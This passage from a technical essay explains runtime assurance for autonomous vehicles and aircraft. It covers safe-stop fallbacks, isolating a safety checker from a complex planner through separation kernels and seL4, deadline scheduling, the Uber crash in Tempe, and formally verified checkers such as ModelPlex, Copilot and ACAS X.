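Stopping is not always safe for a car, because a stationary car in a live motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop, and might not see a car stopped just round a bend soon enough. Braking in the lane satisfies the checker's rule about the van but creates the kind of danger the rule was meant to prevent.

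Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, gave an experimental car a fallback with two layers. When a fault occurs, the first layer looks for a place to stop, preferably outside the active lanes. It does this in three steps:

1. It takes a set of precomputed stopping paths suited to the car's current speed.
2. It removes any path that crosses an obstacle.
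3. It scores the rest by where and when the car would stop, and chooses the best.

If this layer fails, the second layer brakes as hard as possible. Krook and colleagues concede that emergency braking doesn't generally leave the car in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, but they consider it safer than driving on with a critical fault. After either kind of stop, the car can't drive again until someone has repaired it and restarted the software.

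In tests, the car pulled over after its satellite positioning failed. Krook and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a model, to show that the car makes a safe stop or an emergency stop whenever a sensor fails. The proof covers the decision to stop and assumes that the brakes work. It can't show that the shoulder is wide enough or the obstacle map is right.

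Pulling over is a better fallback than emergency braking, but it requires a larger trusted base. Emergency braking needs little more than the brakes, while pulling over also needs steering, a map of nearby obstacles and a way to choose where to stop. Engineers who want to keep the kernel small have to accept that it will sometimes stop the car in a bad place.

In some situations no safe action exists. If a child runs out from behind a parked lorry five metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the car leaves the recoverable set without any mistake by the planner. The guarantee no longer applies, but braking is still worthwhile because it reduces the impact speed. Engineers can prevent such cases only by making the car drive more slowly.

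### Commands that close off later options

The command to enter the valley is harmless when the aircraft carries it out but leaves no way out later. To prevent this, no permitted command may remove the last safe action further on, a property that Hobbs and colleagues call viability. A correct recoverable set has this property by definition, but only for the quantities that the engineers included. A set defined by gaps and speeds, for example, does not account for fuel.

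In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested what happens when a checker leaves such quantities out. In their simulation, a car had to visit certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. They inserted faulty commands that were safe for the car but ruined the mission, such as one to skip a checkpoint. They ran each method 108 times.

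A Simplex checker that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no checker. A second checker tested the mission rules against the car's current state. It detected a fault in 41% of the runs, but the success rate stayed at 44% because it often reacted after the mission had become much harder to save. A third checker predicted whether the car could still finish the mission after each command. It raised the success rate to 73% and roughly halved the number of entries into restricted areas.

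The comparison between the second and third checkers is the most useful result, because both had mission rules but only the third looked ahead. The evidence is limited, since the simulation was small and most of the failures would not have injured anyone. Even the best checker left more than a quarter of the missions unfinished. But the same problem could affect safety wherever a fallback uses up a limited resource. A checker that tests each command only for collisions would let a drone fly too far out to sea to return on its remaining battery.

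Given these difficulties, Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance in some cases. It adds cost, testing and parts that can fail, and it gives attackers more to attack. They would leave it out if the system isn't critical to safety or to its mission, if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, or if a simple controller could do the whole job. The last case is worth considering whenever a project already has a verified fallback. SOTER's fallback flew the drone's course by itself in 24 seconds, and an operator who finds that fast enough doesn't need the faster controller or the checker that monitors it.

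## Can the checker be isolated from the component it checks?

A verified fallback is no use if the planner can stop it from running. The proofs about kernels assume that outside software can't change the checker's stored values or reach the machinery directly, and engineers have to build something that makes this true. Ordinary programming errors in the planner can defeat its checker in several ways:

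| What the planner does | Defence |
|---|---|
| Overwrites the checker's memory | Hardware that limits which memory each program can use |
| Keeps the processor busy when the checker is due to run | A timer that takes the processor away |
| Transmits constantly on a shared bus | A guardian that blocks transmissions outside an assigned slot |
| Corrupts or delays the checker's inputs | Separate buffers, and data with an expiry time |
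| Sends commands to the brakes by another path | Brake controls that only the kernel can reach |
| Tells another device to write into the checker's memory | Hardware that limits the memory each device can use |

Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, gives examples from spacecraft. He attributes the loss of the Soviet probe Phobos 1 to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. The American lunar probe Clementine failed after a software fault put garbage on an unguarded bus, and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. On the Venus probe Magellan, a program got stuck in a loop that only reset the watchdog timer, so the timer never went off.

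### Separation in memory

The simplest way to isolate two programs is to run them on separate computers, joined only by the wires they need. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed a small program called a separation kernel that reproduces this arrangement on one processor. Programs running on it should be unable to detect that they share a machine. A separation kernel has no rules about what the programs may do, so it could isolate a safety kernel's checker but not serve as the checker.

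A British government laboratory had already built such a kernel for a PDP-11 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each program had a fixed area of memory, and each device belonged permanently to one program. The kernel excluded direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory while bypassing the processor and its protection.

To prove that a separation kernel works, engineers show that whenever the kernel carries out an operation for the planner, the planner gets the result it would get on its own private machine, and the state visible to the checker does not change. Similar conditions cover devices. This would prove total isolation, but the planner has to send commands to the checker. Rushby's solution "cuts" the permitted channel on paper. If the two programs communicate through a shared mailbox, the engineers replace it with two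 unconnected mailboxes and prove that the programs are then completely isolated, which shows that the original mailbox was the only channel between them.

Most processors enforce the separation between the checker and the component with a memory management unit, which compares every memory access with a table of the memory the running program may use. Only the kernel can change the table. Modern processors generally treat device controls as memory locations, so the same unit can reserve the brake controls for the safety kernel.

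The unit itself can fail. If radiation flips one bit in its table, a program's memory accesses could consistently land in another program's area. Where designers can choose the unit, Rushby recommends one that tolerates faults, or one that only checks addresses and doesn't translate them, so that breaking the separation would take two faults.

Engineers can also insert checks into a program's machine code before each risky memory access. Rushby cites a measured slowdown of only 4%. However, engineers must analyse every program they modify this way, including each new planner, whereas the memory management unit requires no such analysis.

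### Separation in time

The PDP-11 kernel let each program run until it gave up the processor. This didn't threaten secrecy, which was the kernel's purpose, but on such a kernel a planner stuck in a loop would keep a checker from running. Rushby's 1999 report therefore sets two requirements for aircraft computers that run several functions. Spatial partitioning means software in one partition can't change another's software or private data, or command its devices. Temporal partitioning means software in one partition can't affect the service another gets from shared resources, including how fast, how often and how punctually they respond.

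If the planner can't affect the checker, engineers can test and certify the checker on the real computer without the planner, because the checker behaves the same whether the planner's partition is occupied or empty. If they can't show this separation, they have to develop the planner to the checker's integrity level, because a fault in the planner could disable the checker.

A kernel usually guarantees the checker processor time with a fixed schedule. It might give the checker 20 milliseconds in every 100, and set a timer whenever it hands the processor to the planner. When the timer expires, the kernel takes the processor back. This may not be enough if the planner was using a device that the checker needs. The kernel could take the device back too, but the planner may have left it halfway through an operation. Rushby concludes that partitions shouldn't share devices directly. Each shared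 device should belong to a small trusted partition that handles requests from the others.

Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor, can also slow the checker during its own slot. Even recording an interrupt for later takes a little processor time, so a faulty camera could cause delays by sending them constantly. Under a fixed schedule, the kernel therefore has to block interrupts meant for other partitions, or the planner has to look for new camera data during its own slot.

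A checker on a different computer may still share a bus with the planner, and a computer that transmits constantly, which engineers call a "babbling idiot", can block other messages on that bus. A bus guardian is a small device with its own clock and a copy of the transmission schedule. It connects its computer to the bus only in the assigned slots. The guardian has to fail independently of the computer, which is hard to achieve fully. In one design that Rushby describes, the guardian took its timing signals from the computer it guarded. If that computer lost track of time, so did the guardian, and the computer could briefly transmit in the wrong slots. The guardian cut the computer off after missing a set number of expected messages.

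The checker also has to protect itself from data that the planner can legitimately send. The planner may be able to write to their shared buffer whenever it is running, so it could change a command after the checker has tested it but before the checker sends it on. The checker should copy the command first and test the copy. Old sensor data is also a risk. Rushby describes the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's proposal to attach an expiry time to each measurement. At 20 m/s, the gap to a parked van shrinks by a metre every 50 milliseconds, so if the stopping rule allows for a one-metre error, an otherwise exact measurement should expire after 50 milliseconds.

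### What the seL4 proof guarantees

The strongest evidence that a kernel can isolate programs from each other comes from seL4, a microkernel first verified in 2009. A microkernel is an operating system kernel that contains only the few functions that need full control of the processor. Everything else, including file systems and device drivers, runs as separate programs.

Klein (2009) reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and its proof had 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and most of the rest into reusable tools. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, using the kernel in student projects and adapting it to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. Verification found another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification.

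The effort of verification is one reason to keep such a kernel small. According to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*, this effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Changes can also take a lot of work. Klein describes a new feature that affected less than 5% of the code but required about a person-year of re-verification, because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof.

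The central result for seL4 is functional correctness, which means that its C code does only what its specification allows. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, which is a token that names the object and the permitted operations. A further proof, of integrity, shows that no program can change data beyond what its capabilities allow. If the engineers give the planner one capability for sending commands to the checker and none for the brakes, the planner can't reach the brakes through the processor.

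Engineers still have to assign the capabilities correctly, and a system can contain tens of thousands of capabilities and objects. Tools can generate the assignments from a diagram of the system and prove that they match it. But if the diagram connects the planner directly to the brakes, the tools will create that connection.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs, which engineers have to establish by other means. The hardware must work as documented. About 340 lines of low-level code (in the Arm version) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that use direct memory access (DMA) must be absent or behave properly. The last assumption matters for a learned planner, because the graphics processors and other accelerators that run large neural networks usually use DMA. Engineers can confine these devices with an IOMMU, which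 restricts the memory a device can access, as a memory management unit does for programs, but they have to configure it correctly.

A fault disclosed in July 2026 shows that the assumptions can fail. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes an error in how the kernel manages cache, a small fast memory next to the processor. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with the right capabilities could use the error to crash the kernel. All earlier versions were affected, including verified ones, because the proof had assumed that cache management was correct. The standard tools for building seL4 systems don't give ordinary components the capabilities needed to trigger the crash, so a planner in a system built with them probably couldn't have caused it by accident. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the next release followed an audit of code outside the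 proofs.

The guarantees about time are newer and weaker than those about memory. One configuration of seL4 can limit each program's use of the processor. In Heiser's example, a control task needs 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100, and a network driver may interrupt it for up to 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver can take at most 20% of the processor's time, so the control task finishes within 25 milliseconds if nothing else interrupts it. In March 2026, Heiser expected verification of this configuration to finish in 2027. By July, its functional correctness proof was complete for 64-bit RISC-V processors but still under way for 64-bit Arm.

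Engineers also need to know the longest time the kernel's own operations can take. The original analysis of these times was for Arm processors that are now mostly obsolete. Heiser reports that researchers have redone the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors, although Sillitoe (2026) says this work began only recently.

### An attack on a helicopter in flight

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested seL4 on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. A flight computer controlled the aircraft, and a mission computer handled the camera, navigation and communication with the ground. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original system and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

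Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages:

1. They put all of it, including its Linux operating system, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. This step added no protection but made the next ones possible.
2. They split the software into separate parts, with only the connections each part needed.
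3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts in a language that rules out many common programming errors, and ran them directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.
4. They examined what an attacker could do from each part.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while the attackers tried again. They had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. The attackers couldn't escape the virtual machine or affect the safe operation of the aircraft. They could still send false data through the permitted channel, so the mission manager checked the camera's data.

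This is strong evidence for isolation, because the attackers were looking for a way out and a faulty planner wouldn't be. But it only covers rules that follow from which parts are connected, such as "The camera software can't send commands to the flight computer." A rule like "The car always stops short of the van" also depends on how the checker calculates, and isolation can't make that calculation correct. The argument linking the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was also informal.

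Carmakers have begun to use seL4 as well. Heiser reports that the Chinese company NIO has built it into production electric cars since 2024.

### Running the safety task on time

The fallback must be safe from interference and must also finish by a deadline. Late fallbacks caused the drone crashes in the SOTER simulation. In *Mixed-Trust Scheduling*, de Niz, Andersson and colleagues propose a way to prevent this while still running the planner on an ordinary operating system.

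One design runs the operating system and the planner in a virtual machine on top of a verified hypervisor, the program that creates and controls virtual machines. The safety task runs inside the hypervisor and stays idle if the planner finishes on time. Otherwise, a timer in the hypervisor starts the safety task, which produces a safe default action, such as hovering for a drone. The timer works even if the planner has frozen or its operating system has crashed, so the design also covers faults of omission.

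The timing argument has to show that the safety task always finishes before the deadline. The timer is therefore set to

*E* = *D* − *R*

where *E* is how long the planner may run before the timer goes off, *D* is the deadline and *R* is the longest the safety task could take to finish once it is due.

Suppose the car needs a command every 100 milliseconds, and the task that applies the brakes takes 3 milliseconds. The hypervisor also runs two other safety tasks, a more urgent one that takes 4 milliseconds and a less urgent one that takes 2. The hypervisor never interrupts a safety task that has started. In the worst case, the less urgent task has just started when braking is due, and the more urgent one becomes due before it finishes. Braking then finishes after 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 milliseconds, assuming the more urgent task doesn't repeat within that time. The timer must therefore go off after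 100 − 9 = 91 milliseconds.

The engineers also check that a planner that is working properly always finishes within 91 milliseconds, including the time it spends waiting for other tasks, so that the timer doesn't interrupt it. The guarantee fails if they underestimate the running time of a safety task. If they underestimate the planner's running time, the car brakes unnecessarily but still meets the deadline, because the planner runs only when no safety task is waiting.

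De Niz and colleagues implemented the scheme on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer. Their analysis assumes a single-core processor and covers only late commands, so a checker is still needed for wrong commands that arrive on time.

KARYON, a European research project of the early 2010s, applied a similar division to vehicles that cooperate by radio. Its complex components could be late or wrong, while a safety kernel with predictable timing limited what the vehicle could do. A car could follow another closely while it received reliable data from that car, but had to increase the gap when the data became too old or uncertain. The project's researchers proposed giving the kernel its own partition, with reserved memory and processor time, so that a busy application couldn't delay it.

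### One chip or several

Partitioning on one processor can't protect the checker if that processor fails. Rushby notes that some commercial processors had design errors that let an ordinary program freeze the whole chip. A frozen processor may not respond even to a timer, so recovery may require an external reset.

Chip makers offer two partial remedies. In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. This comparison detects a random fault in one core but not a programming error, so it doesn't replace partitioning. A safety island is a small processor, often a lockstep pair, on the same chip as the main processors but with its own memory and usually its own clock and power supply. It can keep running when the main processors crash, but overheating or physical damage to the chip could disable them all.

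Running the checker on a separate computer isolates it further. In many airliners, flight-control functions use a command computer that drives a control surface and a monitor computer that calculates independently and disconnects the first if they disagree. Rushby's "Gold Standard" is an idealised version of this separation, in which every partition has its own processor and dedicated wires. He explains that aircraft makers wanted to move away from such separation because each computer adds cost, weight, heat and maintenance, and a large airliner could already have as many as 50 processors among its major functions. For a car, one small extra processor for the checker is a more modest expense. Separate computers may still share a power supply or a sensor, so a single fault could make both fail (a common-cause failure).

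Modern chips with several cores fall between these arrangements. The planner and the checker can run on different cores, so neither takes the other's processor time, but the cores usually share memory and some of the cache. Suppose the checker takes 4 milliseconds when the other cores are idle, and heavy memory traffic from the planner slows it by a factor of three. It will need 12 milliseconds and overrun a 10-millisecond slot, even though the planner hasn't accessed the checker's memory or used its core. An accelerator can cause the same delay. Rushby warned in 1999 that DMA transfers for one partition could slow the memory for another.

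Engineers can reserve part of the cache for the checker, limit how much memory traffic each core and accelerator may generate, or pause the other cores while the checker runs. All of these slow the planner and require details about the chip that manufacturers don't always publish. The proofs for seL4 currently apply only to a single core. Heiser reports that verification of a multicore version is in progress, but that proof alone would not limit delays in shared memory.

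### The Uber crash in Tempe

A checker on separate hardware gives no protection if the system's builders disconnect it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had a Volvo automatic emergency braking system with its own sensors, but it was switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

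The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid reacting to false alarms, and was relying on the human operator to intervene in an emergency. The board gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

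The board identified two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so the two could interfere. The brakes also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. Engineers could have solved these problems of isolation and brake control without improving the planner. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that a simple, independent checker already in the car would probably have saved her life. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on while Uber's computer was driving.

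## Can the checker be proved correct?

Isolation protects a checker from the planner but not from its own errors. To prove that a checker works, engineers need a chain of five claims. The table applies them to a small wheeled robot that must not hit an obstacle. The robot has a top speed of 25 centimetres a second and makes a decision at least every 0.22 seconds, so it travels at most 5.5 centimetres between decisions.

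| Claim | For the robot | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule keeps the physical model safe | If the robot drives only with 5.5 cm to spare, the model never reaches a collision | Proof |
| The algorithm enforces the rule | The test passes only commands that the rule allows | Proof |
| The source code implements the algorithm | Rounding never makes the code accept a command that exact arithmetic would reject | Proof |
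| The compiled program matches the source code | The processor's instructions do what the source code specifies | Proof, or trust in the compiler |
| The model fits the world | The robot really is this slow, and the obstacle stays where it is | Measurement, testing and checks during operation |

The first four claims can be proved mathematically because each is about how one written description relates to another. The fifth is about how a description relates to the world, so it needs empirical evidence. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof about a model applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model adequately describes it.

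The robot comes from *VeriPhy*, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), who built what they call the first automatic way to turn a proved physical model into proved machine code.

### Proof by invariant

The robot's kernel has two operations:

- "Drive" sets any speed from zero to 25 centimetres a second. The kernel permits it only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away.
- "Stop" sets the speed to zero. The kernel always permits it.

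The safety rule is that the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero. The model is simplified, with a robot that stops instantly and an obstacle that doesn't move. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, the distance is zero or more, because the engineers assume that the robot doesn't begin inside an obstacle.
2. If the distance is zero or more and the kernel performs "stop", the distance doesn't change.
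3. If the kernel performs "drive", the distance is at least 5.5 centimetres. The robot covers no more than that before the next decision, so the distance stays at zero or more throughout.

As with the X-ray source, every sequence starts in a safe state and consists only of these operations, so the rule holds for sequences of any length.

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. Trying to prove one can expose a wrong number. If an engineer had set the limit for "drive" at 5 centimetres, the third step would fail, because a robot 5.2 centimetres from the obstacle could travel 5.5 centimetres.

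The safety rule alone is often too weak to be an invariant. A car outside the recoverable set may not have hit anything yet, but its fallback can no longer prevent a crash. The engineers need a stronger condition that implies the rule and that the car can maintain. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, use

gap > *v*² / 2(*B* − *D*)

where *v* is the speed, *B* is the braking rate and *D* is the most that a disturbance, such as a downhill slope, could work against the brakes. At 20 m/s with brakes that slow the car by 6 m/s², the gap must exceed 33 metres without a disturbance and 40 metres with one of 1 m/s². The proof then has to show that the starting conditions imply this stronger condition, that it implies the safety rule, and that each round of control and motion preserves it.

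Finding the invariant is usually the part that takes human insight. Fulton and Platzer point out that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind, so engineers combine their own work with automated search. Bohrer and colleagues report that for models like the robot's, the theorem prover KeYmaera X typically finishes the proof by itself once someone supplies the invariants.

### ModelPlex and the robot

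ModelPlex is a method for deriving a checker from a proved model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe how the theorem prover turns the model into a formula that a computer can test in every control cycle. The main part of the robot's formula is

(*d* ≥ 5.5 and 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 25) or *v* = 0

where *d* is the measured distance in centimetres and *v* is the speed that the complex component requests. The prover also produces a proof that the model allows every command that passes. This establishes the second claim in the chain without any knowledge of how the complex component chose the speed.

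ModelPlex then checks the model itself. When the robot next reads its sensors, *t* seconds after its last decision, the checker tests whether

*t* ≤ 0.22 and *d* ≥ *v*(0.22 − *t*)

The second condition requires enough room for the rest of the cycle. Suppose the robot starts 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle at full speed and takes a reading after 0.18 seconds. It should have one centimetre left, exactly what the formula requires. If the obstacle has moved half a centimetre towards the robot, the reading is 0.5 centimetres and the test fails. The proof no longer applies, so the checker raises an alarm.

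An obstacle that moved 10 centimetres closer while the robot was half a metre away would also contradict the model, but the test would pass because plenty of room remains. Bohrer and colleagues chose this looser test because real sensors always deviate a little, so a test that compared the robot's position with the exact prediction would fail constantly. But the looser test may raise the alarm only when very little room is left.

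Like ModelPlex, a Simplex checker switches to a fallback, but ModelPlex adds a test of the physical model and a proof that its tests are the right ones. ModelPlex can't guarantee a safe outcome after the model has failed. Mitsch and Platzer show that the fallback is safe only if there is a limit on how far the world can depart from the model. Without that limit, stopping the robot is the best available response, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

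Bohrer and colleagues also had to establish the claims about source code and compilation. The proof uses exact real numbers, but their program stores 32-bit whole numbers. The program therefore represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, rounding outwards so that the true value always lies between them. If the bounds leave a comparison undecided, the program treats the command as unsafe and uses the fallback. CakeML, an existing compiler with its own proof of correctness, produces the machine code.

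They tested the result on a cheap robot with a laser distance sensor. A deliberately faulty controller drove the robot towards an obstacle from 75 centimetres away and jumped to full speed as it got close. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. In other runs the obstacle moved towards the robot, and the checker detected that the model no longer applied.

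The sensor could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres and detected obstacles only about 94% of the time in typical indoor conditions. The proof of the final program treats each reading as exact, so the engineers had to add a safety margin based on measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state, but engineers still have to find out how wrong a sensor can be.

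The proof also relies on a trusted base that includes about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two theorem provers, a program that solves arithmetic problems, and a small parser that reads the proofs. The complex component must also be unable to write to the checker's memory, the kind of guarantee seL4's proof provides.

### Copilot and the thermostat

Engineers can also write the rule in a specialised language and generate the checker's code from it. Wika did this for safety kernels in the 1990s, and *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* describes the language and the program that turns its rules into source code. Generating the code avoids mistakes in translating a rule by hand, but a bug in the generator could introduce new ones.

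Copilot, which NASA uses on experimental vehicles, is a modern language of this sort. Its programs describe streams, which are sequences of values over time, and its compiler translates them into C, a language common in embedded computers. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, illustrate it with a thermostat:

- Average the last five temperature readings.
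- If the average is below 18 degrees, call the function that turns the heating on.
- If it is above 21 degrees, call the function that turns the heating off.

In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C program can't store all of it, so it keeps five values, which all start at 19.5 degrees, and overwrites the oldest at each step. If the first reading is 38.2, the average rises to 23.2 and the program turns the heating off. If the next is 5.9, the average falls to 20.5 and the program does nothing.

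Scott and colleagues built a tool, CopilotVerifier, that proves the C program always behaves as the Copilot program specifies. This is another proof by invariant, but the invariant now connects two programs: the five stored values equal the corresponding five values of the stream. The tool first proves that this is true at the start, which takes five small proofs. It then assumes that the values match at some arbitrary moment, runs both programs for one step with symbols in place of numbers, and proves that they still match. This takes another 44 proofs:

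- 10 show that the stored values agree with the stream.
- 30 show that the program never reads or writes outside its list of five.
- 4 show that both programs call the same heating functions with the same values.

An automatic solver handles all 49. CopilotVerifier repeats the process for every checker that Copilot generates, so its developers didn't have to prove the whole compiler correct. They finished the tool in just under a year, writing 1,854 lines of code for it and another 871 in an existing library. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, although it covers a far more complicated program.

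When Scott and colleagues ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples, they found unsafe uses of memory, incorrect C code and differences in meaning between Copilot and C. For example, Copilot defines the sign of zero as 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A checker that used the sign of a speed could have treated a stopped vehicle as moving forward. Copilot's developers have since fixed these errors.

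CopilotVerifier has also checked a rule for keeping drones clear of other aircraft. The rule combines the aircraft's current separation with predictions of how close they will come and when. The tool took less than a second to prove that the C code matches the rule.

That proof was quick partly because the tool doesn't calculate with decimal numbers by default. Instead, it shows that both programs apply the same operations in the same order, so the C program should round its results as the specification does. But nobody has shown that the rounding is harmless, whereas the robot's upper and lower bounds do show this. CopilotVerifier also relies on an ordinary C compiler, and examines the program before that compiler has made most of its optimisations. If engineers optimise the version they install, they have to trust the compiler to do so correctly.

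Copilot checkers have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers supported the flights with CopilotVerifier's proofs, but used randomised tests and measurements to show that the checkers wouldn't crash or use too much time or memory. These flights show that engineers can use verified checkers on real aircraft, though Scott and colleagues don't report how often the warnings were right. In a safety kernel, the function that Copilot calls would have to take control rather than just give a warning, and the engineers would have to verify that function separately.

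### Unsafe advice in ACAS X

Showing that an algorithm enforces a rule is harder if nobody designed it around that rule. One example is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners developed under the FAA's lead. It tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid one of these. Its designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a computer then optimised a large table of scores for the possible advice. The main aim was to minimise near collisions, and the second was to avoid disturbing pilots.

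Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined a version of this table while ACAS X was still in development. One part of the table had 698,819 points and another had 38,053,125, and the system combined values from both. Proving each combination safe separately was infeasible, so they worked in three stages:

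1. For each type of advice, they described the safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
2. They used a theorem prover to show that aircraft in a safe region really do avoid one, given a model of how they move.
3. A computer compared the advice at the table's grid points with the safe regions.

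Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, directly towards each other, and closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot responds at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the rest of the required 100 feet. The two aircraft must still be at least 500 feet apart at that point, so they must be at least 500 + 800 × 5.5, or 4,900 feet, apart when the advice arrives. If the table gave this advice at 4,000 feet, the comparison would mark it as potentially unsafe.

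The full analysis allows the pilot up to five seconds to react to most advice and assumes the aircraft might accelerate the wrong way in the meantime. This makes the required distance much larger.

The second and third stages needed different versions of the rule. The first requires the aircraft to stay far enough apart at every future moment. It is easy to understand and use in a proof, but slow to test. The second replaces "every future moment" with direct formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly. Jeannin and colleagues proved the two equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same pair as a case study in replacing a clear model with a faster one without losing its safety proof.

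Jeannin and colleagues used the comparison to identify provably safe parts of the table. They also found situations in which following the advice could lead to a near collision, and reported these to the developers. The optimisation had made near collisions rare on average, but this didn't rule out bad advice in particular situations.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that aircraft would come too close, because the analysis rejects advice unless it stays safe indefinitely, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. The positive results also assume perfect sensors and aircraft that don't turn, and they exclude adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight, such as those for nearby ground.

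Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models an encounter as a game in which the two pilots make decisions independently. According to the paper, the core table has at least half a trillion cases. The safe regions don't depend on the contents of the table, so engineers can reuse them when the table changes.

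According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), one ACAS X proof needed hundreds of hours of human interaction. The paper's method removes some of that work by deriving the direct formulas automatically from an aircraft's path.

### Deliberately altered specifications

Engineers can also look for weaknesses in their tests through mutation testing, in which they deliberately introduce a small mistake into a program and see whether the existing tests detect it. *From Fault Injection to Mutant Injection* (Rodriguez-Navas, Graydon and Bate, 2013) proposes applying this idea to the specifications of safety kernels, together with model checking and tests generated from a model.

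For the robot, an altered specification might permit "drive" at any distance above zero. A model checker could search for a case where the original and altered versions behave differently, such as a request to drive from 3 centimetres away. The engineers would then send this request to the real kernel, which would be faulty if it allowed it. They would also have found a gap in their existing tests if those never included such a request.

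This method is useful when part of the chain has been tested instead of proved, for example because the compiler is unverified. Altering the specification can also reveal a weak safety rule. If engineers delete a condition and every proof still succeeds, either the condition was unnecessary or the rule doesn't cover the danger the condition was meant to prevent. Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues presented the method as a proposal, so it has less support than the proofs for Copilot or the robot.

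Even a fully proved kernel can fail if its processor develops a fault or runs it late. In *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino therefore considered adding hardware that monitors a safety kernel's functions without interfering with them, and applied the idea to the KARYON vehicle kernel.

### A perfect proof of the wrong rule

Sceptics object that a proof is of little use if the rule is wrong. If an engineer typed 81 instead of 18 in the thermostat program, CopilotVerifier would prove that the C code correctly calls for heat at every temperature below 81 degrees. Scott and colleagues accept this limit. They distinguish verification, which shows that the code matches the specification, from validation, which shows that the specification expresses what people wanted, and their tool does only verification.

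One reply is to extend the proof to cover more of the design. The thermostat's proof starts from the numbers the engineer typed. The robot's proof starts from the physical outcome the engineers want to prevent, so a limit of 5 centimetres would make it fail. But the engineers still have to choose the right outcome and describe the physics accurately.

Rushby gives another reply in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*. A proof about a system shows that certain assumptions, together with the design, imply a safety claim. An automated prover won't accept the proof until the engineers have stated every assumption it needs. They can then look for evidence for each one, consider what would happen if it were false, and perhaps have the checker test it during operation. This doesn't make the assumptions true, but it gives people who don't understand the proof a list they can dispute.

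Testing an assumption during operation can cause harm too. Rushby describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went out of control on 12 May 1997. The aircraft's sensors correctly reported a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, but the electronics treated this as implausible and reset part of the system. The pilots lost their instruments during the recovery attempt.

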